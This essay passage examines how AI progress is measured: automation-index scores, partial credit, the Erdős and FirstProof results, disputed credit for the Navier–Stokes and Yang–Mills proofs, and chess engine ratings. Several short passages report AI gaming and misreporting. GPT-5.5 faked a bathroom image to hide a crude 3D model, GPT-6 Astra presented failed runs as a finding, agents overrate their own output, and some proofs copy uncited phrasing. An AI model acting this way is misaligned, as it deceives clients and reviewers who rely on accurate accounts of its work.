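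Some of that failed work was almost useless. A human editor who receives eight seconds of an eight-minute video still has nearly everything left to do. But agents also produced web games that ran properly and only looked amateurish. To finish one, the client might have needed an artist for a day instead of a developer for a week. Both kinds of failure count as zero toward the automation rate, and nobody published an estimate of how many hours of human work remained.

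Mazeika and colleagues did publish one measure of partial progress. They had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The agents ranged from 411 to 509, and newer ones generally did better. ChatGPT agent had the third-highest rating but the second-lowest automation rate of the six, so the ratings reflect differences that the automation rate does not, and they suggest that the agents were improving below the threshold. A rating shows which agent came closer to finishing, but it would be hard to convert 509 into a share of the job.

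Scores then began to rise, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 4.17%. Less than eight months after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026, and the benchmark table in its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for the model. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

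Whether 41.3% was predictable from the earlier scores depends on the curve fitted to them. A rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months is about 1.7 percentage points a month, or one doubling every three months. Extended to early November, the straight line gives about 23%, which is far too low, and the doubling gives about 45%, which is roughly right. The compounding formula gives some reason to prefer the doubling, since pⁿ grows roughly exponentially while it is small. The doubling can't continue for long, because at that pace the score would pass 100% in the spring of 2027. Even measured from the straight line, the discontinuity equals only about 11 months of progress at the earlier rate.

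In October 2025, however, there was no trend to extend, and the 2.5% score amounted to about six projects. The score itself became a useful warning only in mid-2026, perhaps five months before the 41.3% result.

Part of the rise came from better tools around the models. The Center for AI Safety gave its newer agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a critic, a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. Worker agents tend to overrate their own output, and the critic improved the results, much as the checker did in the 20-step job.

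Anthropic's table may also show the threshold effect. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the automation rate rose by 23 points, but on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, the share of grading criteria that the model met rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. The two tests set different tasks, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Under the simple formula, agents should fail more often on projects that take people longer, if those projects have more steps and every step carries the same risk. METR's time horizons, which measure coding ability by the length of task a model can complete, rely on that pattern. The Center for AI Safety looked for it in the index but found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time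 game. These failures look more like the job with one impossible step than the job with 20 slightly risky ones. For such projects, the score may jump whenever a model acquires the missing skill, and counting finished steps would not show when that will happen.

### The case for counting only finished work

One argument for counting only complete success is that a client who orders a floor plan can't build from two-thirds of one. On this view, partial credit makes an AI system look better than it is.

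*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results against a list of criteria for human employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues call that "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models may also be less than 65% of the way to doing these tasks, since they may have met the easier criteria first. In one pilot experiment, Astra did most of the steps but reached the wrong conclusion. It set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

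Mazeika and colleagues also tried detailed checklists for each project, but dropped them because an agent could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

This objection seems right for someone deciding whether to use an AI today. A forecaster, though, wants to know how soon the work will pass, and a zero is almost no help with that. Epoch's test shows why it is useful to keep both figures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models in a later round met the employee standard either. By that verdict alone, the two rounds would look the same for every model. Meanwhile, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A score for the whole job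 would not show individual tasks reaching the standard one at a time.

Partial work is also worth more in some fields than in others. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark gives no credit for a proof that one conjecture implies another famous one, but they note that mathematicians value such a proof and may regard it as the last word on the subject.

Even when a model has a high all-or-nothing score, such as 41.3%, someone has to check which deliverables are good before users have finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for this and tuned it on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have seen that the actual 3D model was crude.

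Whether work counts as finished depends on how large a task is being scored. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. A complete project is therefore only one step in a freelancer's job, so 41.3% is a kind of partial credit toward that job.

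### What counts as solving an Erdős problem

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent on 700 Erdős problems that were then marked as open on Thomas Bloom's website. The number of successes depended heavily on what they counted, even though it might seem easier in mathematics to say when a task is complete.

| What one counts | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
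|---|---|---|
| Answers that Aletheia put forward as possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the question that Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| New solutions that Aletheia found autonomously | 4 | 0.6% |

In 50 of its 63 correct answers, Aletheia had read the question in a way that Erdős plainly did not intend and that often made it trivial. Nine of the other 13 problems already had answers in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these answers and apparently rediscovered the other four. One problem was nearly identical to one from a 2012 selection test for China's school mathematics team, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled another, seemingly without its authors noticing. Of the remaining four of the 13 answers, two solved only one part of a problem with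 several parts. The experts thought that none of these four would make a research paper by itself, though one led to a paper after mathematicians and AI extended it together.

So a journalist could have justifiably reported Aletheia's success rate as 31.5% (63 of the 200 graded answers), 6.5% (13 of the 200), 0.6% or zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the same 13 results as five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, since someone may still find an older solution.

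The run also gives a rough idea of how much checking helps. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 problems to Deep Think, a reasoning system with the same underlying model but without Aletheia's separate checking and revising. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computing power as Aletheia. The comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia had already solved.

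Even this careful breakdown showed little about progress on harder problems, because almost all the successes were on easy ones. Feng and colleagues concluded that many of the open problems were still open because they were obscure, not difficult. Less than six months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from the same website. Adamczewski and Bloom count this disproof among three AI solutions that marked a turning point. By 1 August, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI had released results on ten open problems, all with machine-checked proofs. Somebody who knew exactly how many of Aletheia's answers were correct, intended and new would still have had little idea that AI would solve hard problems next.

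### Progress before the first solution

A better example of a warning is the calculation of constants called eigenweights, which led to one of Aletheia's papers. Feng and two other mathematicians, Yun and Zhang, had worked out some families of these constants but did not know how to find them all. One of the families they had solved became a problem on an internal DeepMind benchmark.

At first no model could solve the problem, so an all-or-nothing score would have been zero every time. But the developers also tracked partial progress, and saw the attempts improve as they gave the models more computing time. Eventually the version of Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main school competition, solved it. The three mathematicians liked its solution better than their own and put it in their paper instead.

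That success encouraged them to give Aletheia the general problem, which they had not been able to solve. Aletheia solved it using methods from algebraic combinatorics that they did not know. The attempts had produced visible partial progress, then a complete solution to a known problem, and then an autonomous solution to an open one. Anyone following them had reason to expect the second stage and try for the third, but the benchmark was private, so outsiders saw only the finished papers.

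This is one case, and Feng and colleagues reported it because it ended well. The models made no autonomous progress on most of the other research-level problems in the same effort. Nobody has reported how many problems showed promising partial answers and then stalled, and we would need that number to judge how reliable a sign such answers are. The mathematicians also knew the answer to the first problem in advance, which made a near miss much easier to recognise than it would be on the general problem, where they had no answer to compare with.

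## What "human in the loop" reports leave out

A benchmark fixes how much of the task the AI has to do, but reports of real work are often vaguer. Many say that an AI system worked "with a human in the loop", which means that a person chose, corrected, checked or approved something. Readers can't tell from this phrase what the person did.

Suppose a translation agency handles a 100-page manual every year. In year 1, AI translates ten pages of standard warnings and a translator does the other 90. AI translates more pages each year until, in year 5, it translates all 100 and the translator only signs the certificate. The agency can truthfully report "AI translation with a human in the loop" in all five years, even though the translator's share falls from 90 pages to none. If the agency drops the signature in year 6, its report changes to "fully automated", and readers may think AI has suddenly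 improved.

### The jobs a person can do

In research, a person in the loop may do any of seven jobs, and each can be anything from decisive to trivial.

| Job | When it decides the result | When it hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | spotting an open question that is within reach | pasting in a published list of questions |
| Giving hints | supplying the key idea | telling the AI to keep going |
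| Selecting among outputs | finding the one correct proof among many wrong ones | passing on the only output |
| Correcting | rebuilding a broken argument | fixing a misprint |
| Checking | spending weeks on an expert reading | running a program that checks the proof |
| Physical work | carrying out a delicate experiment | loading samples into a machine |
| Approving | deciding whether the evidence is good enough | signing without reading |

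Selection is easy to underrate because the person selecting doesn't change the output. If a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one correct proof in 20 attempts. An expert who can recognise a correct proof and publishes only that one makes the model look almost nine times as reliable as it is. But if a proof-checking program can select the proof, it is fair to credit the machine with the 88%.

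People can also do the detailed work while the AI supplies the plan. Feng and colleagues describe this reversal of the usual roles for the paper on interacting particles that Google DeepMind's Aletheia helped produce. Aletheia proposed the strategy and several key lemmas, and the two human authors worked out the proof. In places, they kept only Aletheia's statements and proved them independently.

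Some reports are much more exact. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) lists by number the seven lemmas and propositions that AI helped to prove, so readers can look them up and judge how much they matter. Its authors had the main ideas by February 2026 and used AI for these technical results near the end. They also say that conversations with ChatGPT in 2025 about existing geometric tools were "extremely helpful", but that contribution is harder to measure.

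At the other extreme, Anthropic describes an eleven-day run in which Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning they wrote out a proof in Lean. Staff occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal. People did none of the mathematics in this run and nearly all of it in the paper with seven AI-proved results, yet "human in the loop" would be true of both.

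A report of "no human in the loop" can leave out the work people did before the run began. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) uses that description for Aria, a team of AI agents that took about 16 days to prove 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a framework for reasoning about computer programs. The only human action required was starting the run, which rules out hints and corrections along the way. But the lemmas came from an existing project, so people had already decided what was worth proving. Similarly, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor, so a headline saying that AI had proved it in eleven days would also credit the AI with their work.

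### FirstProof and the meaning of "autonomous"

The FirstProof challenge in February 2026 showed how open the word "autonomous" is to interpretation. A group of academic mathematicians released ten problems from their own research, whose solutions they had not published, and gave everyone eight days to try AI on them. Under their guidelines, an AI "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of the problem. But participants ran their own tests, and nobody verified that they had followed the guidelines.

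Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems. They pasted in the problems unchanged, then used a fixed prompt to have another Gemini system check the answers and format them as papers. Nobody edited an answer or asked a follow-up question. The experts they consulted unanimously accepted its answers to five problems, and five out of seven accepted its answer to the sixth, Problem 8. Those seven broadly agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether the answer's sketchy steps needed more than minor revision. Aletheia returned no answer to the other four problems.

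People did influence the score in one way, by choosing between answers. Two versions of Aletheia tried every problem, and the team used its own expertise to pick a preferred answer to each. If Problem 8 counts, one version solved four problems and the other five, while the preferred answers covered all six solved problems. Feng and colleagues point out that choosing among many attempts could bring "a potentially huge performance advantage", although the rules seemed to allow it. With only two versions, the gain was one problem over the better version.

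OpenAI proposed answers to six problems from an internal model. Experts soon found a flaw in one and, as Feng and colleagues understand it, consider the other five correct. OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided the model but didn't disclose how. The Aletheia team counted an answer as autonomous if nobody intervened between the problem and the final text, though experts could still judge the answers and choose between them. OpenAI's set fails that test because it included answers reached with guidance. It may also fail FirstProof's own test, depending on what the guidance was. A hint such as "the third step is where the difficulty lies" helps to isolate the core of the problem, while "try again" contains no mathematics.

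So a score of six to five would be misleading. Readers should keep in mind that this account of OpenAI's answers comes from a competitor. The Aletheia team also discusses a harder case, in which a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a technical point and the AI makes the argument more rigorous in response. They think the result could still count as autonomous if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the reviewer added no mathematical ideas. But the reviewer needs expertise to know which point to ask about.

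For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves, giving four AI systems ten new problems on machines they controlled (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system had 24 hours and no further human input, and had to log what it did. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed" in this batch and "not verified" in February's. Expert referees passed at least one answer to seven of the ten problems. For a more informal public experiment, the organisers asked participants to submit complete transcripts showing what people had done.

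People still chose the problems, and each one already had a human proof of at most eight pages. Nobody can guarantee that an open problem has a proof that short. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding a good conjecture at least as important as proving it, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find one.

The autonomous answers also contained human work. Several systems' solutions to Problem 2 borrowed phrasing, terminology and even labels from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, without citing it. The organisers say they would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human submission. Feng and colleagues warn of a less visible version, "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. Even a transcript showing that nobody helped during the run can't reveal what the model had learned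 beforehand.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem led to a much bigger argument about earlier human work. The problem is whether the smooth motion of a three-dimensional fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that this can happen if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to formalise and verify it.

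OpenAI describes its staff's role in some detail. They chose the problems and gave different versions to separate groups of agents. One group solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used the company's coding agent, Codex, to pool the best insights from each group. According to OpenAI, the later prompts drew on the agents' own results. If so, people managed the search but didn't supply the mathematics, and that division of work is hard to fit into a headline. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, in Quanta Magazine, credits AI in its title and "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in the line below it.

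The complaint about credit was about the work people had done before the run. Quanta Magazine traces the recent progress to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found evidence that the Euler equations could break down inside a cylinder. In 2021, Luis Martínez-Zoroa's doctoral dissertation introduced a different approach that builds a singularity out of infinitely many well-behaved layers. By 2023, he and his former adviser, Diego Córdoba, had used this approach to show a breakdown in a version of the Euler equations with an irregular force, though the prize problem required a smooth one.

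Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, took that step for the Euler equations in August 2026, with help from several AI models. They worked together privately, not on behalf of their employers, and announced their result about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. Buckmaster credited the underlying ideas to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the pair the heroes of the story. According to Quanta, both AI-enabled teams relied heavily on their work. The main text of OpenAI's announcement does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

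Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from his and Alpöge's unpublished work. Live Science reports that he called OpenAI's use of an external force "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else trying that route. The pair had used OpenAI's products in their research. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the broader question of whether researchers can safely trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work.

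OpenAI denied this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, and pointed out that its own agents had solved the version without one. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. The Navier–Stokes proof, however, used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American.

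The similar method is weak evidence of copying. Both teams could build on the same published papers, and OpenAI's agents had access to a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (The Pioneer, 2026) notes that the pair had been working for about a year, so that statement does not cover the whole project.

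Even if no mathematics leaked, OpenAI had learned something from other people. It began the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The pair had not solved the prize problem, but the rumours suggested that such a problem could be solved. Judging whether a problem can be solved is part of choosing it, and a transcript that began with the first prompt would leave out the rumours.

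People also disagree about how much the agents solved. The official problem allows an external force, so the proof settles it as written. But many experts had in mind a fluid without one, and Scientific American reports that some may regard the solution as a loophole. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says mathematicians expect the forced version to be much easier.

The same work reports that Alpöge later posted a "heavily AI-assisted" proof for the unforced equations and, in November, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found "working with Claude". He released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Checking those lines by computer doesn't show who had the main idea, and "working with Claude" could describe almost any division of labour in the table of seven jobs.

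### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI took a different approach with its next physics results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, called the AI-produced manuscripts "raw research data" and said that the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise efforts to understand them. One claimed result was that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

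A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof. Lean could confirm that the argument was valid, but not that it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones.

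By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The AI had proved what OpenAI said it had, but experts had to work out how to confirm it. If full autonomy includes every step from the stated problem to an accepted result, this case was not fully autonomous.

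The committee also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited." Its statement doesn't name that work, so it doesn't show how much of the construction was new. Even if this criticism is right, the proof could still be correct, and the model could still have had no human help during the run.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a large release of results on 6 October, OpenAI had already committed to improving citations and exposition in later releases. Calling the manuscripts raw data is also a partial defence, because readers don't expect raw data to include a full history of the subject. But the Yang–Mills announcement came only 20 days after that commitment, and the credit was still inadequate.

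The 6 October release shows how little readers may learn about what people contributed to a result. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results, all credited to "OpenAI" with no human authors. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used. For the rest, nobody outside the company could check whether the prompt gave only the problem or also included a useful hint. The release was more informative about failures, since readers could compare the 372 successes with about 4,000 attempted problems, a success rate of roughly 9%.

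### Incentives to hide AI and to overstate it

Authors who fear stigma and know that a person must answer for the paper have reason to play down what AI did, but the prospect of publicity can lead them to overstate it. Feng and colleagues write that AI's proponents have "obvious incentives to exaggerate" its mathematical abilities. They also see a "somewhat perverse incentive" for mathematicians to overstate AI's contribution to their own work, since this brings them much more attention.

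Exaggerated claims spread immediately on social media but are hard to correct quickly, because only a handful of people may be able to judge a given result and peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year. People also tend to publicise successes and leave out failures, which makes the AI look more reliable than it is.

This judgment comes from informed insiders, who do not say how many papers overstate AI's part. Feng and colleagues did their work under Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how people judge its models and its competitors'. But they discussed the subject with 11 other mathematicians, one of them affiliated with the company, and found a strong desire for openness about AI's role and the importance of the results.

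Which incentive is stronger probably depends on the work. A biologist who has AI clean a dataset will get no headlines for saying so, and may worry about what a reviewer will think. A company launching a model has a strong incentive to say that it solved a famous problem. Some researchers now feel they need to protect their own share of the credit. The Yang–Mills–Higgs paper lists three talks from early 2026 that presented its ideas, and notes that these ideas predate the latest AI breakthroughs.

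### How overstatement makes progress look abrupt

Suppose a problem is ten steps from a solution. People take eight of the steps over ten years, and an AI takes the last two in a weekend. If the announcement says only that AI solved the problem, the AI will seem to have taken all ten steps in a weekend.

The short version of the Navier–Stokes story is that AI agents took 88 hours to answer a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. This leaves out the evidence from 2013, the new method in 2021, the result with an irregular force in 2023 and the AI-assisted result with a smooth force in August 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's proof. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed that the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. Anyone who followed the work from 2013 could see that opinion changing.

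The result is still partly surprising when the human groundwork is included. That groundwork showed that the problem was becoming easier to solve, but not that a machine would solve it. OpenAI's agents also finished in days a step that had held up specialists for years, and they settled the unforced Euler question in about 50 hours along the way. Those are signs of a real gain in capability, but reports overstate the gain when they measure it by all the progress made since the original question was posed.

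The two reporting errors can produce a larger jump together than either would alone. Suppose AI does three of ten steps in one project, five in the next and seven in a third, which solves a famous problem. The papers on the first two projects leave out AI's work, and the company's announcement of the third leaves out the people's. The reports then show AI doing zero steps, zero steps and ten steps, although the true number rose by two each time. If all three reports had made the same error, they would have shown no change.

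## Chess

In mathematics, it can be hard to tell how much of a result came from a person and how much from an AI. Tournament chess has kept their work separate, because players may not consult a program during an ordinary game, and a program that plays chooses its own moves. A machine's victory over the world champion still surprised many people, so AI progress can look sudden even when people aren't getting the credit for shared work.

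### From beginner to world champion

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which rise when a player does better than expected against rated opponents and fall when the player does worse. A beginner has about 800 points, a master 2,200 and a grandmaster at least 2,500. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures machines' progress from 1957, when the first complete chess program played at roughly beginner level, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). The highest human rating by then was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Machines therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, gaining an average of 43 points a year. The starting point is uncertain because it comes from a graph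 whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, describes the years between in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. In 1968, the Scottish master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 but lost one game to the program Chess 4.7, the first game a machine had won against a master. In the early 1980s, Cray Blitz and Belle became the first machines to earn master-level ratings. In 1988, HiTech won a match against the grandmaster Arnold Denker, and Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament and earned a rating of 2,552. IBM's Deep Blue, which grew out of Deep Thought, beat Kasparov in 1997.

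Regan lists the machines' scores in the main matches, counting a win as one point and a draw as half:

| Year | Machine | Opponent | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | David Levy | 1.5 out of 6 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Garry Kasparov | 0 out of 2 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 2 out of 6 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 3.5 out of 6 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 |
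| 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov | 3 out of 6 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5 out of 6 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 6 |

The best human players and the best computers were nearly equal from 1997 until at least 2003. IBM retired Deep Blue after its victory, and the programs that drew with Kramnik and Kasparov ran on smaller systems. By 2006, a program on an ordinary four-core PC could beat the world champion.

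The 1997 match was also very close. Deep Blue won the sixth and last game, and a draw would have tied the match. IBM had upgraded the machine heavily since its defeat the year before, but its moves show no clear improvement. Regan rated the moves by comparing them with a later program's choices, and put Deep Blue at 2,915 in 1996 and 2,850 in 1997. Both figures have margins of error of around 200 points, so the machine may well have improved. Still, the change from defeat to victory was much clearer than any change in the quality of play.

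AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten or more years' progress in the SSDF's yearly ratings between 1984 and 2018, but the ratings do contain one of four years' progress in 2008. The SSDF had started using faster computers at the same time as it introduced Rybka 3, a much stronger program. The average program on the list gained about 120 points. Other rating lists also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, although their testers were using the same computers as before. So the one notable jump came partly from better software and partly from the SSDF's faster computers.

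### Steady progress and sudden equality

In *Horses*, an essay from December 2025, Anthropic researcher Andy Jones argues that engines improved steadily for two centuries but suddenly became equivalent to horses. He says chess programs also caught up with human players suddenly, after steady gains of about 50 rating points a year. By his account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

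The Elo system has a formula for checking this. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each expect 50% of the points. A player who is 200 points ahead expects 76%, and one who is 400 points ahead expects 91%. A player needs a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points, to expect exactly 90%. A grandmaster's expected score therefore drops from 90% to 10% when a lead of 382 points becomes a deficit of 382, a swing of about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years instead of ten. In ten years, the expected score would fall only from 81% to 19%.

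The starting date also seems too late. In 2000, Deep Junior scored 4.5 out of 9 against a strong field in Dortmund, so good players were already scoring only about half the points against the best programs. A swing from about 1990 to 2005 would fit the match results much better.

Jones is still right that a steady climb in ratings looks uneven when people judge it by results. If a machine gains 50 points a year on a champion whose rating stays the same, the formula gives it an expected score of 1% sixteen years before it draws level, 9% eight years before and 24% four years before. Anyone who followed only its games against the champion would see almost no progress for decades and then a fairly quick rise. But even at its fastest, the expected score rises by only about seven percentage points a year.

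Counting only who won the match makes the change steeper. If no games are drawn, a machine 100 points behind the champion has a 13% chance of winning a six-game match outright, and four years later, when it is 100 points ahead, it has a 63% chance. Its expected score per game rises only from 36% to 64% over the same period. This threshold effect is milder than the one in the 20-step job.

### Draws and rating lists

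An expected score counts each draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A grandmaster with an expected score of 90% might win 90 games out of 100 and lose 10, or win 80 and draw 20. Jones describes going from winning 90% of games to losing 90%. If the remaining 10% are draws, the expected score falls from 95% to 5%, which requires a swing of about 1,020 points, or 20 years.

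Draws also limit how high a rating can go. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), Regan considers a player rated 2,800 who can draw one game in fifty against any opponent. Even a perfect opponent would score at most 99% against this player, which corresponds to a lead of about 800 points. That would put perfect play at no more than about 3,600. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) used a similar estimate to predict that the gains of 50 points a year would continue for only a couple more years. The top SSDF rating was 3,529 at one point in 2019 and 3,558 in July 2020. Near such a ceiling, a flat rating curve would show only that programs had little left to gain at chess.

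The date when machines overtook people depends on the rating list. The SSDF rates programs by playing them against each other, so it has to tie their ratings to the human scale some other way. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the SSDF lowered all its ratings three times in 1985 and 1986, by between 17 and 49 points each time. In August 2000 it lowered them by another 100 points, equal to two years of progress at the usual rate. The list also leaves out purpose-built machines such as Deep Blue, because it covers programs on standard computers. That helps explain why machines passed the best human rating on the SSDF list nine years after Kasparov's defeat.

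Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued on a computer chess forum that the list also exaggerated the differences between programs. The programs all relied on the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, so a slightly better program beat its rivals more heavily than it would beat people. If he was right, 50 points on the list were worth fewer than 50 against a grandmaster.

The formula seems to exaggerate differences between people too. In a report for FIDE, the international chess federation, Sonas (2024) examined five years of games against opponents with ratings near 1,400. Every group of weaker players scored better than the formula predicts. Grandmasters may not follow the same pattern, but if they do, a 90% score requires a rating lead of more than 382 points. With both corrections, the shift from human to machine dominance would be slower than the formula predicts.

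### People and engines together

*Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) recounts that after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov began promoting advanced chess in 1998. In advanced chess, each player works with one computer. Some of the world's top players competed this way in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002. Freestyle chess then allowed teams to use any number of computers. Its largest tournaments were a series of eight between 2005 and 2008.

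Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle tournament in June 2005 using three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1,685 and 1,398 and reports that they beat teams of strong grandmasters. Without computers, a grandmaster would expect to score over 99% against either of them. The amateurs must have contributed something other than ordinary chess skill, most likely skill at managing the chess programs, or engines.

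To find out whether such teams really played better than engines alone, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, compared 129 games from three freestyle finals in 2007 and 2008 with 84 games between leading engines of the same period. They rated the moves instead of the results:

1. The engine Rybka 3 gave a value to every reasonable move in each position.
2. The researchers fitted a model with two numbers, one for how well the players noticed small differences in value and one for how consistently they avoided large mistakes.
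3. They used the model to project the average error that such players would make on a standard set of positions.
4. They converted this error into an Elo rating, using games by people with known ratings.

They repeated the comparison without the moves after move 60, because engines playing alone often continued for much longer than the teams did.

| Players | Rating from all moves | Rating up to move 60 |
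|---|---|---|
| Human-engine teams, 2007–08 | 3,106 | 3,112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2,985 | 3,056 |
| Engines alone, November 2013 | 3,083 | 3,096 |

Over whole games, the teams led the engines of their time by 121 points, an expected score of 67%. Up to move 60, they led by 56 points, an expected score of 58%, so more than half of their advantage came from the long endings of the engines' games.

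It is hard to say how much of the remaining lead came from people. A freestyle team could run several computers at once, whereas each engine in the comparison used a single processor core, but the engines had more time to think. The ratings are also uncertain at this level. In the 2012 version of the method, Regan based the conversion from errors to ratings on people rated between 2,200 and 2,700, so a figure of 3,106 is an extrapolation. Many of the teams had also used earlier versions of Rybka, which may have raised Rybka 3's evaluations of their moves.

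For this reason, Regan used a different engine, Stockfish 4, as the judge in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 performances by teams with 849 by engines. Teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for choosing the same move as Stockfish, but slightly less than half of the best scores on two measures of error. The first result is less impressive than it looks because teams steered games towards positions with only one good move, where it is easier to agree with an engine. In the 2014 comparison, Regan and colleagues calculated that an ordinary grandmaster would choose the engine's favourite move 54.5% of the time in the teams' positions and 50.0% of the time in the engines' positions.

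### When people stopped adding anything

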